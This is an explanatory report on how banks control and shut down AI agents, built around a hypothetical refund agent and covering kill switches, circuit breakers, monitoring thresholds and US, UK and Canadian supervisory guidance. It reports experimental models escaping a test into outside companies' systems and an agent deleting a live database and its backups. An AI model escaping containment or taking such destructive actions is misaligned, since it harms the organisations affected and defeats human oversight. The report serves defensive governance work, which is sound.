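An agent can have an identity and a spending limit, but a regulator can't hold it accountable. JPMorgan Chase would therefore make identifiable people responsible for each agent, its approved use, its controls, and the material decisions or actions taken through its workflow. The bank distinguishes this accountability from oversight (monitoring and intervening), some of which software can do.

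The new US model guidance drops the term "model owner" and does not cover agents, so a bank that names an owner for its refund agent does so under its own policies. Choosing an owner is harder when one agent relies on another. If the agent that reads statements misreads a date, causing the refund agent to pay the wrong customer, the two agents' owners can blame each other. A bank can avoid this by naming one owner for the whole refund process, provided that the owner can change the agents' limits or withdraw them from use.

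### What have banks tightened?

In a story carried by Hindustan Times on 23 November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents. The banks were reacting to an incident in July, when experimental OpenAI models got out of a test and into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. No bank had suffered a similar incident. The table shows how many of Reuters' sources described each measure.

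| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | 4 |
| Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | 4 |
| Restricting agents' credentials, activities and systems | 2 |
| Bringing agents into existing identity and access programmes | 2 |
| Keeping test environments apart from everyday banking systems | 2 |
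| Keeping passwords and records beyond agents' reach | 1 |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | 1 |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 |

These measures closely resemble the first four practices in JPMorgan Chase's letter, which is some evidence that banks are applying those practices. But the sources are anonymous, and the story does not link any measure to a named bank. It is also unclear whether the measures described by only one source are common or exist at only one bank.

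Some of the controls existed before the incident. Three sources told Reuters that banks had tested, reinforced or extended existing controls as needed. In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* described two kinds of agent at BNY that lacked broad access to company information. One wrote fixes for security weaknesses and then submitted them to a manager for approval.

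Capping an agent's workload is a crude but useful way to limit runaway repetition. If the bank capped the refund agent at 50,000 refunds a day, it could pay out at most $4 million at the average refund of $80, about $544,000 more than on a normal day. A per-minute cap would stop a runaway agent sooner, but neither cap would catch the 2% fault.

### What did the banks ask of NIST?

A bank can design its own policy service, but agents from different companies also need a common way to prove their identity and permissions. In March 2026, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute wrote to NIST, which was collecting comments on the security of AI agents. They asked for voluntary guidance that did not favour any technology, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026).

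The associations made two main requests. The first was a "nutrition label" for agents, a standard set of facts for due diligence with additional facts for riskier or more complex agents. The label would cover an agent's purpose, the data it depends on and its safeguards, without revealing sensitive details. The second was a set of nonbinding reference architectures, or worked examples of secure designs, for connecting one firm's automated systems to another's.

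The associations wrote that such examples would help a bank determine "which automated system is acting, what it is authorized to do" and what records exist if something goes wrong (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*). Community banks asked for much the same under the name "Know Your Agent", and also wanted to know who had approved the agent's authority (Independent Banker's *Guidance on AI agent systems must reflect the realities of community banking* (2026)).

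The worked examples would probably be more useful than the label. A label doesn't restrict what an agent can do, and it goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. A shared design could let the bank's policy service verify another company's agent and refuse a payment the agent had no authority to request. But voluntary guidance can't require that company to adopt the design. JPMorgan Chase seemed to recognise this problem in July, when it asked for policy expectations that would set minimum controls for technology providers.

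NIST received more than 930 comments, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Its *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. A separate NIST project on agent identity led to the October tenets. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had proposed that the project start with agents inside an organisation and leave those from untrusted outside sources until later. Banks may therefore have to wait longest for help with outside agents, over which they have the least control.

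### When a permitted action is wrong

The policy service would allow all 864 wrong refunds that the 2% fault produces each day, because each is of ordinary size and goes to the right account. Cybersecurity rules have a similar gap. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

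The bank could write more of its refund policy into the service. For example, if customers are entitled to only one late-fee refund a year, a program can count the earlier ones. Suppose half of the wrong refunds break a rule of this kind. The service would stop 432 a day and allow the other 432, which would cost the bank about $35,000. The remaining refunds depend on matters such as whether a customer's explanation is believable. A program can't settle those with fixed rules, which is why the bank uses an agent.

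*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* raises a broader version of this objection. Trading firms have used rules engines, programs that check trades against fixed limits, for about twenty years. The paper calls them necessary but not sufficient, because they restrict what a system may do but don't show whether the way it makes decisions has drifted since validation.

One of its examples is an agent that approves or declines card payments. A bank sees fraud losses immediately, but it rarely makes a careful estimate of the harm of declining an honest customer. If the agent's training target undervalues that harm, the agent may decline too many payments, perhaps disproportionately from one group of customers. Each decline is within the agent's permissions, so a rules engine would not flag any of them.

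The paper proposes detecting drift by measuring how closely an agent's decisions follow their costs and comparing the result with the level at validation. The basic measure is covariance, which shows how much two quantities move together. The bank can calculate it from past decisions and costs without seeing inside the model. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data that its own code generates.

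The method would have trouble with the refund agent. Suppose half of all claims deserve a refund, and the bank counts a refund it owed as a gain of 1 and one it didn't owe as a loss of 1. The covariance between that value and the agent's decision to pay is 0.50 if the agent is always right, and falls only to about 0.49 during the 2% fault. The bank would also need to know which refunds it had owed, which is the slow part. The paper is right that rules can't reveal drift, but even with its monitor, people or an AI monitor would still need to read cases.

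### When the limits are too loose or too tight

A policy service enforces whatever rules the bank gives it, including bad ones. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, deleted a live database and its backups after running into mismatched credentials. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. A narrower rule could have let it delete only temporary files.

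If one service makes every decision, one mistake also affects every agent that depends on it. If somebody enters a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, all copies of the refund agent get the wrong limit at once. Changes to the rules therefore need the same testing and second approval as changes to the agent. At Knight Capital, no second person checked the technician's installation.

Limits that are too tight delay customers and cost the bank money. If the policy service wrongly escalates 3% of valid refunds, about 1,300 customers a day wait for a person to review their refund. At two minutes per refund, those reviews take 43 hours of staff time, or more than five shifts.

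The bank also has to set the limits before it knows everything the agent will need. BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that agents are hard to control with fixed policies because they switch between tools and behave unpredictably, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is mainly a problem when deciding in advance which records and tools the agent may use. Checking a finished action is easier, since a $500 limit applies however the agent arrived at the refund. Booth and colleagues asked how an organisation can establish least privilege when it can't fully predict an agent's actions, and left the question open for comment.

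NIST has described one approach, a "flight plan", which is a range of actions that the bank approves in advance, as @IT reports. The refund agent's plan might allow it to read the claim, look up the fee and propose a refund. If it tried to open a mortgage file, the bank's systems would stop it. Usually that would be right, but if a customer says that a late mortgage transfer caused the fee, the plan would block the agent from a file it needs to decide the claim.

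The bank could start with a narrow plan and use the log of refused requests to decide what to add. Staff would have to judge each addition by whether a refund requires it. If they grant whatever the agent keeps requesting, its access will gradually widen until the plan no longer limits it.

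## How do banks propose to stop an agent and recover?

Limits on an agent's access and spending still let some wrong actions through, so a bank also needs a way to stop the agent and repair the damage. In its letter to the FSB, under the seventh practice, "Circuit Breakers, Resiliency, and Human Override", JPMorgan Chase says firms should consider keeping the ability to halt, suspend, constrain or override an agent, or to revoke its access. For riskier agents, firms should also plan what happens when the agent can't finish a task safely or when continuing would compound its errors.

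Suppose a new model version introduces the 2% fault at midnight. A full response would have seven steps:

1. **Detect.** The number of suspicious refunds passes a set level.
2. **Pause.** An automatic rule stops new refunds, and incoming claims wait in a queue.
3. **Contain.** Staff work out what else the fault could affect, such as other agents on the same model or messages waiting to go out.
4. **Revoke access.** The security team cancels the agent's credentials.
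5. **Hand over.** People take the urgent claims, and a simpler program handles the ones it can.
6. **Repair.** Staff restore the previous model version, find the wrong refunds and correct customers' accounts.
7. **Restart.** The agent returns with a small share of the claims, and reviewers check its work.

The order in which a bank should pause an agent and revoke its access depends on what went wrong. If someone may have hijacked the agent, the bank should revoke access first, because anyone who has copied the agent's credentials can still use them while it is paused.

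### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or restricts an agent when it passes a measured limit. A kill switch immediately shuts an agent down or revokes its access, usually after a person decides to use it. Circuit breakers suit measurable faults that develop too fast for people to stop. Kill switches are for situations that no rule covers, such as a call from the police to say that criminals have the agent's credentials.

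The Financial Stability Board's June draft doesn't separate the two. It uses "kill switch" for everything from complete shutdown, as in algorithmic trading, to a gradual handover from the system to people. Whatever a bank calls its controls, it has to decide who or what can trigger each one, what each one stops, and who may restart the agent.

Shutting down an agent may not end the work it has started. The agent might have scheduled a batch of messages for the morning or launched a second agent. In the Reuters story that Hindustan Times carried in November, four sources said banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created.

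Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations in August to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. The agency says emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the agent's link to the computers that run its model, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* explains. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

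JPMorgan Chase also suggests assessing whether an agent can recognise poor conditions and stop itself in a controlled way. This ability would help if the claims database went down, because the agent would get an error message, but not with the 2% fault, which gives the agent no such sign.

### One agent or fifty?

If the bank runs 50 agents on the same foundation model, pausing the refund agent leaves 49 others on the new version that caused the fault. Pausing all 50 could stop loan applications and fraud checks that that version handles well. The bank could reasonably start by pausing the agents that move money and having people sample the work of the rest. To do that, it needs an up-to-date record of which agents use which models, prompts and tools.

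OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop one job without stopping the others. OpenAI introduced it in November 2026 for its own research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job sends its own identifier with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission. Once someone cancels that permission, the job gets no more output.

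OpenAI put the check in the software that runs its models because that software is more uniform than its researchers' code, which is scattered and changes often. A bank could do the same by sending all its agents' requests through one gateway and labelling each request with the agent and the model version. Staff could then stop one agent, or every agent on a given version. This wouldn't work for an agent that a supplier runs, because its requests to the model never pass through the bank. The bank could only block that agent's instructions when they reached the bank's own systems.

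If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. A research laboratory would mainly lose time, but a bank that applied the same rule to all 50 agents could lose its fraud checks in the middle of an attack. The bank would do better to decide separately what happens to each agent when Control Room fails. Refunds can wait for an hour, but something has to take over from a fraud agent at once, such as the older scoring model it replaced.

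No single bank can stop other banks' agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that trading agents that react the same way to the same triggers could worsen market swings. The Bank is considering whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. It is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features make agents move together.

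### Which signals would catch the fault?

The letter from the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers lists signals that can trigger a kill switch, including outcomes, speed, use of computing resources, logs of the agent's actions and traces of its decisions. JPMorgan Chase's letter also lists repeated retries and access outside the agent's scope. Neither letter gives any thresholds, so those below are invented.

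The refund agent normally makes 300 refunds in ten minutes, worth about $24,000. Suppose the bank's payment system pauses the agent if it pays out more than $30,000 in any ten minutes.

| Fault | Payments in ten minutes without a cap | When the cap trips | Excess payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of refunds are wrong | $24,480 at most | Never | Up to $69,120 a day |
| Payments rise by a fifth | $28,800 | Never | $691,200 a day |
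| Payments double | $48,000 | After 2.5 minutes | $6,000 |
| Payments rise tenfold | $240,000 | After 17 seconds | $6,000 |

The cap works very well against a runaway like Knight Capital's, but a fault that stays just under it could cost the bank $864,000 a day indefinitely. The 2% fault would stay under even a $25,000 cap, and if claims arrive at random, ordinary variation alone would trip the lower cap in almost a quarter of all ten-minute periods.

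Most of the other signals would miss the fault too. The agent opens the right customer's records, so it stays within its scope. It pays each claim once, so there are no retries.

An outcome measure is much more likely to catch the fault. The AI monitor in the earlier example, which catches 90% of wrong refunds, would flag about 20 refunds an hour on a normal day, most of them false alarms, and about 50 an hour during the fault. The bank could pause the agent whenever the monitor flags 40 or more in an hour. Without a fault, the count would reach 40 only about once in three years, but during the fault it would usually do so in the first full hour.

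If a monitor shares the agent's weaknesses and misses half of the wrong refunds, it would flag only about 36 refunds an hour during the fault, and the rule would trip in about a quarter of those hours.

Staff reviews can provide a second signal. If staff check 1% of refunds as the agent makes them, they will find the third wrong refund an average of about eight hours after the fault begins. By then, the agent will have wrongly paid about $24,000. A rule that pauses the agent after three wrong refunds in one day's sample would cause a false alarm about once every 100 days. Waiting for a fourth wrong refund would reduce false alarms to about once every three years, but the average delay would rise to 11 hours and the loss to $32,000.

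#### Limits on running time

Banks are limiting how long agents can run, but the Reuters story does not describe the limits, which could take at least two forms. A two-minute limit per claim would stop an agent stuck in a loop. An eight-hour limit per session would stop the agent three times a day, whether or not anyone suspected a fault.

With the longer limit, the 2% fault could cost at most about $23,000 before the session ended. But the limit helps only if the bank runs a check before starting the next session, such as testing the agent on a fixed set of claims with known answers. If the session renews automatically, the fault continues.

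#### Pausing when the alarm may be false

A 30-minute pause delays refunds for about 900 customers, so staff will want to check whether an alarm is real before they pause the agent. But the agent keeps paying refunds while they investigate.

In OpenAI's own research, when a monitor flags one of its more capable models during training or tests that involve tools, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers.

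A bank could use the same rule with different deadlines. In 30 minutes of the 2% fault, the refund agent would pay 18 wrong refunds, worth $1,440, so the bank can investigate before pausing it. In the same time, the tenfold runaway would pay out $720,000 without a cap, so the bank has to pause the agent first. For cases between these extremes, the bank could let the agent keep assessing claims but hold its payments until staff finish investigating.

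### Work that is half finished

Stopping an agent usually interrupts tasks in progress. If an agent starts a refund every two seconds and each takes 40 seconds, about 20 are in progress at any moment. Staff then have to handle each one according to how far the agent had got.

| Last step completed | Problem | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim | None | Returns the claim to the queue |
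| Reserved the claim for payment | Nobody else can work on it | Releases the claim |
| Sent the payment | The claim still looks unpaid, so someone may pay it again | Matches the payment to the claim and closes it |
| Closed the claim | The customer does not know | Sends the message |

The most dangerous payment is one that the agent has sent but not recorded, because it could be sent again. If every payment carries its claim number, the payment system can refuse a second one for the same claim, even if a clerk or another agent requests it. JPMorgan Chase wants agents, where appropriate, to be able to pause, return to a known safe state, hand the task to a person or another process, or stop without losing data. For each action the agent can take, the bank can write a reversal step in advance, such as a debit that cancels a mistaken credit. An action with no reversal step should probably require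 human approval.

#### Payments that have left the bank

Stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent. Gulf News points out that staff then have to find out whether the payment is pending, has been completed or can still be stopped. The bank may have no way to recall an instant payment to an account elsewhere.

Delayed settlement gives the bank more time. Suppose it shows each refund to the customer immediately as pending but holds the money for 12 hours. The most it can lose to the 2% fault is then:

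money lost ≈ $2,880 an hour × (hours to detect − 12)

If a bank holds payments for 12 hours and staff detect the fault within that time, it loses nothing. If they notice the fault only in a monthly report, the hold prevents about $35,000 of a $2.1 million loss. Holding payments is therefore worthwhile only if the bank also has a signal that can reveal the fault before the hold ends.

The bank also has to find the wrong refunds among those it is holding. After eight hours and 20 minutes, it would have 15,000 pending refunds, about 300 of them wrong. Checking them all by hand at two minutes each would take 500 hours. The bank could instead run the same claims through the previous model version and have people review only those on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 600 claims, the review would take 20 hours, but it would miss any wrong refund that both versions would pay.

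#### Systems that depend on the agent

JPMorgan Chase lists what an agent may depend on, including the model provider, tools, connectors and data sources. It asks how the agent and the wider process would respond if one of them failed, gave inconsistent answers or changed its behaviour after an update.

Other systems may also depend on the agent. Suppose a customer service agent passes claims to the refund agent and resends any unanswered claim every minute. An hour after the refund agent pauses, 1,800 claims are waiting and the customer service agent is sending about 1,800 requests a minute, 60 times the normal rate. That could overload the queue and prolong the outage. The usual remedy is to double the wait after each attempt, so the customer service agent resends a claim after one minute, then after two more, then after four more. It then resends each claim five times in an hour instead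 of about 60.

### Who does the work in the meantime?

One of Reuters' sources said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt them. These tasks need different backups because most loan applicants can wait a day for an answer, while a bank that checks card payments for fraud has to decide within seconds.

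For refunds, 20 trained clerks who each handle 12 claims an hour could process 1,920 in an eight-hour shift, about 4% of a day's claims. They should take the urgent ones. An ordinary program might pay another third of the day's claims, such as those where the bank's records clearly show the same fee charged twice. Nearly 27,000 claims a day would still be left waiting, which supports the industry groups' doubts about returning to manual work.

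Even a small team has to stay in practice. If an agent has made nearly every refund decision for two years, some of the clerks who knew the policy will have left and the rest will have forgotten the details. The bank could have the backup team review the daily sample of refunds to keep them familiar with the policy. They would also need to process some claims from start to finish every month, because reviewing refunds would not teach them how to issue refunds themselves.

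### Repair and restart

Restoring an earlier version that worked is often the quickest repair. The FSB's draft recommends keeping past versions of prompts and settings so that a bank can restore them. If a supplier controls the versions, the bank needs contract terms that give it timely information, and other controls to make up for what it can't restore itself. A bank can't return to an old model that the developer has already retired.

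A circuit breaker should not reset itself, since the fault may still be there. The agent's named owner could first rerun the claims that went wrong, then give the agent 1% of new claims for a day and have staff check every decision, which takes two people. If the 2% fault remained, about nine of the 432 refunds would be wrong, so a day without errors would be good evidence that the fault was gone.

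The bank then has to clear the backlog, which would be about 54,000 claims after a two-day outage. The $30,000 cap lets the agent make only 75 more refunds than usual every ten minutes, so catching up would take five days. Doubling the agent's normal pace would clear the backlog in little more than a day, but someone would have to raise the cap when the bank has least reason to trust the agent. Deciding on a temporary limit before any outage is safer.

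The FSB's draft also recommends looking for the root cause after an incident and reconsidering controls after a near miss. A false alarm can be useful in the same way, because it shows whether the pause and the handover worked.

### How quickly can a bank stop an agent?

No bank appears to have published a measured stopping time for its agents or the results of a shutdown drill. Reuters' sources describe reviews of kill switches and tests of backup processes, but give no times or failure rates. JPMorgan Chase presents most of its seventh practice as suggestions for firms to consider, and discusses agents in critical services as a future possibility.

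The closest published figure comes from an AI developer, OpenAI, which says Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. According to Raj, the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store that helps the system handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. The 35 seconds excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the research program may keep running without the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or the number of false alarms.

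A 35-second delay would be acceptable for the refund agent's 2% fault, because the agent would probably make at most one wrong refund in that time. In the tenfold runaway, the agent would pay out $14,000 during the delay, and at Knight Capital's rate of loss the delay would have cost about $6 million. For fast faults, a cap that blocks the next payment in the payment system is therefore better than a command to stop the model.

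Banks can already rehearse such events. According to the FSB's draft, a British industry group maintains a library of severe but plausible scenarios for banks' resilience tests. The 2026 edition added AI scenarios, including one in which an attacker uses AI agents to get past a bank's controls and create staff accounts. A bank could write a similar exercise for its own refund agent. It would record the minutes from the first wrong refund to the alarm, from the alarm to the decision, and from the decision to the last payment. It would then count the claims that staff lost or paid twice.

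## What do supervisors ask for, and what do banks have in place?

In April 2026 the US banking agencies left AI agents out of their new model guidance. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, partly filled that gap on 4 November by introducing a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate how banks use AI.

The OCC's term "Super Intelligence" is misleading because it covers everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's promise and potential, not only AI that outperforms people. Even a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours counts. The term comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, as PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) explains. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

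According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. It mainly covers generative AI and agents, since the April guidance still applies to other models. Mayer Brown notes that no other federal bank regulator had released an AI-specific framework.

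### What is the framework's legal weight?

The framework is advice to examiners and creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to grade themselves against it, treat AI as a separate risk category, or set a separate limit on AI risk. Most of the framework's suggestions are about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

Examiners can still refer to it during an examination. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that requires the bank's management to correct the weakness. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises that departing from the framework does not by itself justify such a finding. The examiner would have to show that the weakness meets the OCC's existing standards for legal violations or unsafe practices.

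Suppose the refund agent tells customers that a $35 fee is non-refundable when the bank's terms allow a refund. The framework sets no binding requirements, so the bank has not violated it, but the bank may have broken the law against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which applies whether a clerk or an agent made the statement. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) points out that the OCC specifically mentions false statements about fees, rates, account status and policies.

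Law firms nevertheless advise banks to prepare for questions based on the framework. Greenberg Traurig recommends treating it as a sign of what currently interests supervisors, and warns against using it as a fixed checklist. Banks may find that advice hard to follow. Many read the 2011 model guidance as requiring a full validation every year, which it did not, and a compliance department could easily turn the framework's 16 components into a checklist.

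### What might an examiner ask?

The OCC groups the 16 components into six "pillars". The table applies each pillar to the refund agent and lists questions an examiner might ask.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | May it refund any fee, or only late fees? |
| Risk | What happens if it acts wrongly | How much could it pay out before anyone noticed? |
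| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | Which system refuses a payment above the limit? |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Who can suspend it at 2 a.m. on a Sunday? |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Who handles urgent claims during a pause? |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | When did the bank last test the pause, and what happened? |

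#### Purpose and permissions

The OCC suggests that a bank describe an agent's purpose in testable terms, much as a supplier contract should. The description could also cover who may start the agent, which data it may use, and when it should ask a person or decline to act.

A bank may record all this before launch and again after a material change, and link it to an inventory entry that names the owner, supplier, permissions, monitoring and backup. The OCC adds that an agent approved for internal research might need another review before it deals with customers. That review would catch a common case in which risk grows because a team builds a tool to look up refund rules, finds it useful, and then connects it to the payment system.

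AI tools that never deal with customers can also pose risks. Crowell & Moring warn that AI coding assistants may deserve a higher risk rating if they can change live systems. An assistant that can edit the program enforcing the refund limit could raise the limit from $500 to $5,000 without issuing any refunds itself.

#### Human oversight

According to National Law Review, the OCC looks at whether the person who approves an AI agent's actions or supervises the agent has the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what it does. Greenberg Traurig adds that high volumes of approvals can undermine oversight, and so can monitoring that leaves too little time to step in.

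Capacity is the hardest of these to provide for the refund agent, because approving every refund would take 60 reviewers at a time. An examiner could detect a shortage by dividing the number of approvals by the hours on the staff rota.

#### Monitoring and resilience

According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A single accuracy figure can hide both of the refund agent's problems. If 0.1% of refunds are normally wrong, the 2% fault lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 98%, and a dashboard set to turn red below 95% would stay green. If the agent also sent one customer's records to another once in every 100,000 refunds, accuracy would barely change, but the bank would expose about 158 customers' records a year.

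Banks have long planned for outages. For an agent that keeps running but makes mistakes, the framework mentions rate limits, circuit breakers, kill switches, fallback processes and ways to compensate customers. It gives no numbers for any of these, so each bank has to set its own limits, such as how many refunds an agent can issue per minute.

Resilience also extends to agents the bank does not control, such as customers' personal AI assistants. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC calls this "channel risk". A bank that tests only its own agents would miss the risk of a sudden surge in requests from other companies' agents, which could happen even if every request came from a genuine customer.

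#### Logs and privacy

A bank needs detailed logs to reconstruct how a wrong refund happened, but prompts and logs can contain sensitive information. Detailed logging is therefore in tension with another part of the framework, data minimisation (keeping no more personal data than necessary), which the OCC also raises.

A customer might explain that a payment was late because of a stay in hospital. The bank needs that explanation to judge whether the refund was correct, but keeping it puts a medical detail in the log. Storing only a link to the customer's file would be more private, but the file may change before anyone investigates. A reasonable compromise is to keep a copy of what the agent saw, let only investigators open it, and delete it once the period for complaints and legal claims has passed.

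### Which risk tier would the refund agent be in?

The OCC's central principle is that "control intensity could increase with the potential consequences" of an agent's failure or misuse, more than with the agent's technical sophistication. In the agency's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

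The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers, with Tier 1 the riskiest. The table combines descriptions and examples from Greenberg Traurig, Jones Day, Legal 500 and PYMNTS.

| Tier | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Critical) | Partly or fully autonomous, with a high impact on consumers or finances | Payment agents that act alone; real-time credit decisions |
| 2 (High) | Below critical | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates |
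| 3 | Between high and lowest risk | |
| 4 (lowest) | Under full human control, with no exposure of sensitive data | Internal tools that never use customer data |

Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may consider. They do not all point the same way for the refund agent.

| Factor | The refund agent | Effect on its tier |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of a decision | A customer gains or loses about $80 | Lowers risk |
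| Reversibility | The bank can correct most credits and refusals, but can't recall a message | Mixed |
| Customer or financial impact | About $3.5 million in payments a day | Raises risk |
| Autonomy | Pays most refunds without approval | Raises risk |
| Data sensitivity | Reads account records and personal explanations | Raises risk |
| Explainability | Records show the payment, but may not show why the agent made it | Raises risk |
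| Provenance | A supplier runs it on another company's model | Raises risk |

The agent most likely belongs in Tier 1, because it starts payments by itself. The best argument for Tier 2 is that an $80 refund hardly has a "high" impact on anyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary leaves some room for that argument, because it describes the top tier as having high consumer or financial impact. In the summary by Jones Day, another law firm, such an impact only has to be possible, together with significant autonomy.

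But the size of each refund is a poor guide to the risk, since the 2% fault could cost $2.1 million in a month through small refunds alone. A bank that classified agents by average transaction size would put one that made ten refunds a day in the same class as one that made 43,200.

How a bank combines the factors can also change an agent's tier, and the OCC doesn't require a particular formula. Suppose a bank scores each factor from 1 to 4, where 4 is the riskiest, and gives the refund agent 2, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The average is about 2.9, which rounds to 3 and puts the agent in Tier 2. If the bank used the highest score instead, the agent would be in Tier 1. This fits the OCC's principle better, because an average lets a low score on one factor offset the power to move money. But using the highest score may put most of a bank's agents in the top tier, leaving the bank no way to decide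 which to examine first.

#### How a change of role changes the tier

The same foundation model could be in any tier, depending on what the bank lets it do.

| Version of the agent | Probable tier |
|---|---|
| Explains the written refund policy to staff and sees no customer data | 4 |
| Summarises a customer's claim for a clerk, without recommending a decision | 3 |
| Recommends a refund, which a clerk approves or rejects | 2 |
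| Sends customers messages about their claims without approval | 2 |
| Pays refunds without approval | 1 |

These placements are judgements based on the OCC's examples, and a supervisor could disagree with them. The placement in the third row depends on whether the clerk really makes the decision. Crowell & Moring advise that a bank may need evidence of the human oversight that its classification relies on, such as records of approvals and interventions. If clerks approve every recommendation within five seconds, an agent classified as Tier 2 works like a Tier 1 agent.

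A bank can therefore lower or raise an agent's risk by removing or adding permissions, without changing the model. For example, a programmer could add a "pay now" button to the third version in an afternoon, which would move the agent up a tier.

### What does the OCC say about validation?

The refund agent gives different outputs for the same input, and its behaviour changes through model updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that "point-in-time validation may be insufficient" for systems with either trait.

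This is a notable but cautious shift for a US bank supervisor. Validation before launch still has a role. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may draw on the principles of model risk management and adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work to the possible consequences, rate of change, variability of outputs and reliance on third parties. The OCC also mentions testing with hostile inputs and using one language model to evaluate another's answers. Consequential, highly autonomous or fast-changing uses may also need more frequent audits.

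The advice does not specify how often a bank should test. Narayanan and Nagaraj's hourly checks and Hsu and colleagues' one-month approvals could both fit the framework. A quarterly test might also fit if the bank keeps the agent's model and prompts unchanged.

Leaving the frequency open is sensible when agents differ so much, but banks then need to justify their choice more carefully. A quarterly committee meeting is a weak reason to check the refund agent only once a quarter, since the agent could lose about $6.2 million to the 2% fault in 90 days. A stronger justification would start with the largest loss the bank will accept. If that is $100,000, the bank has about 35 hours to find and stop the fault, so it needs a daily test and a quick response.

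maximum time to detect and stop = acceptable loss ÷ loss per hour = $100,000 ÷ $2,880 ≈ 35 hours

The limit would be tighter for a more serious fault. At ten times the error rate, the bank would have about three and a half hours, so a daily test would be too slow.

### What are other US supervisors doing?

The OCC's framework does not bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, which supervise many banks that the OCC does not. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a separate AI framework for state examiners, which Steptoe also describes as risk-based. A national bank and a state bank that buy the same refund agent could therefore face different questions from examiners.

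The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in May that the three federal agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, and that the request might inform what supervisors later expect. At about the same time, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for assessing whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

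The agencies had apparently not published the request for information by mid-November. Steptoe's account of the regulatory background, dated 16 November, covers the April guidance and the state supervisors' framework but does not mention it. Even when the agencies publish the request, they will only be collecting comments, and any joint guidance on agents would come later.

### How do other countries' supervisors compare?

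Unlike the US agencies, supervisors in the UK, Canada and Singapore have written rules or proposals broad enough to include AI from the start.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of banks, has a statement on model risk management, SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a method for deciding whether to grant a refund could qualify. How often a bank revalidates a model depends on the model's tier. The PRA also expects banks to have procedures for dealing with models that perform badly, which can include restricting their use.

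Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23, which explicitly covers AI and machine learning, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, a model's level of autonomy can affect its risk rating, which guides how closely and how often the institution reviews it. A Canadian bank would thus have a reason to review an agent more often if it pays refunds than if it only recommends them.

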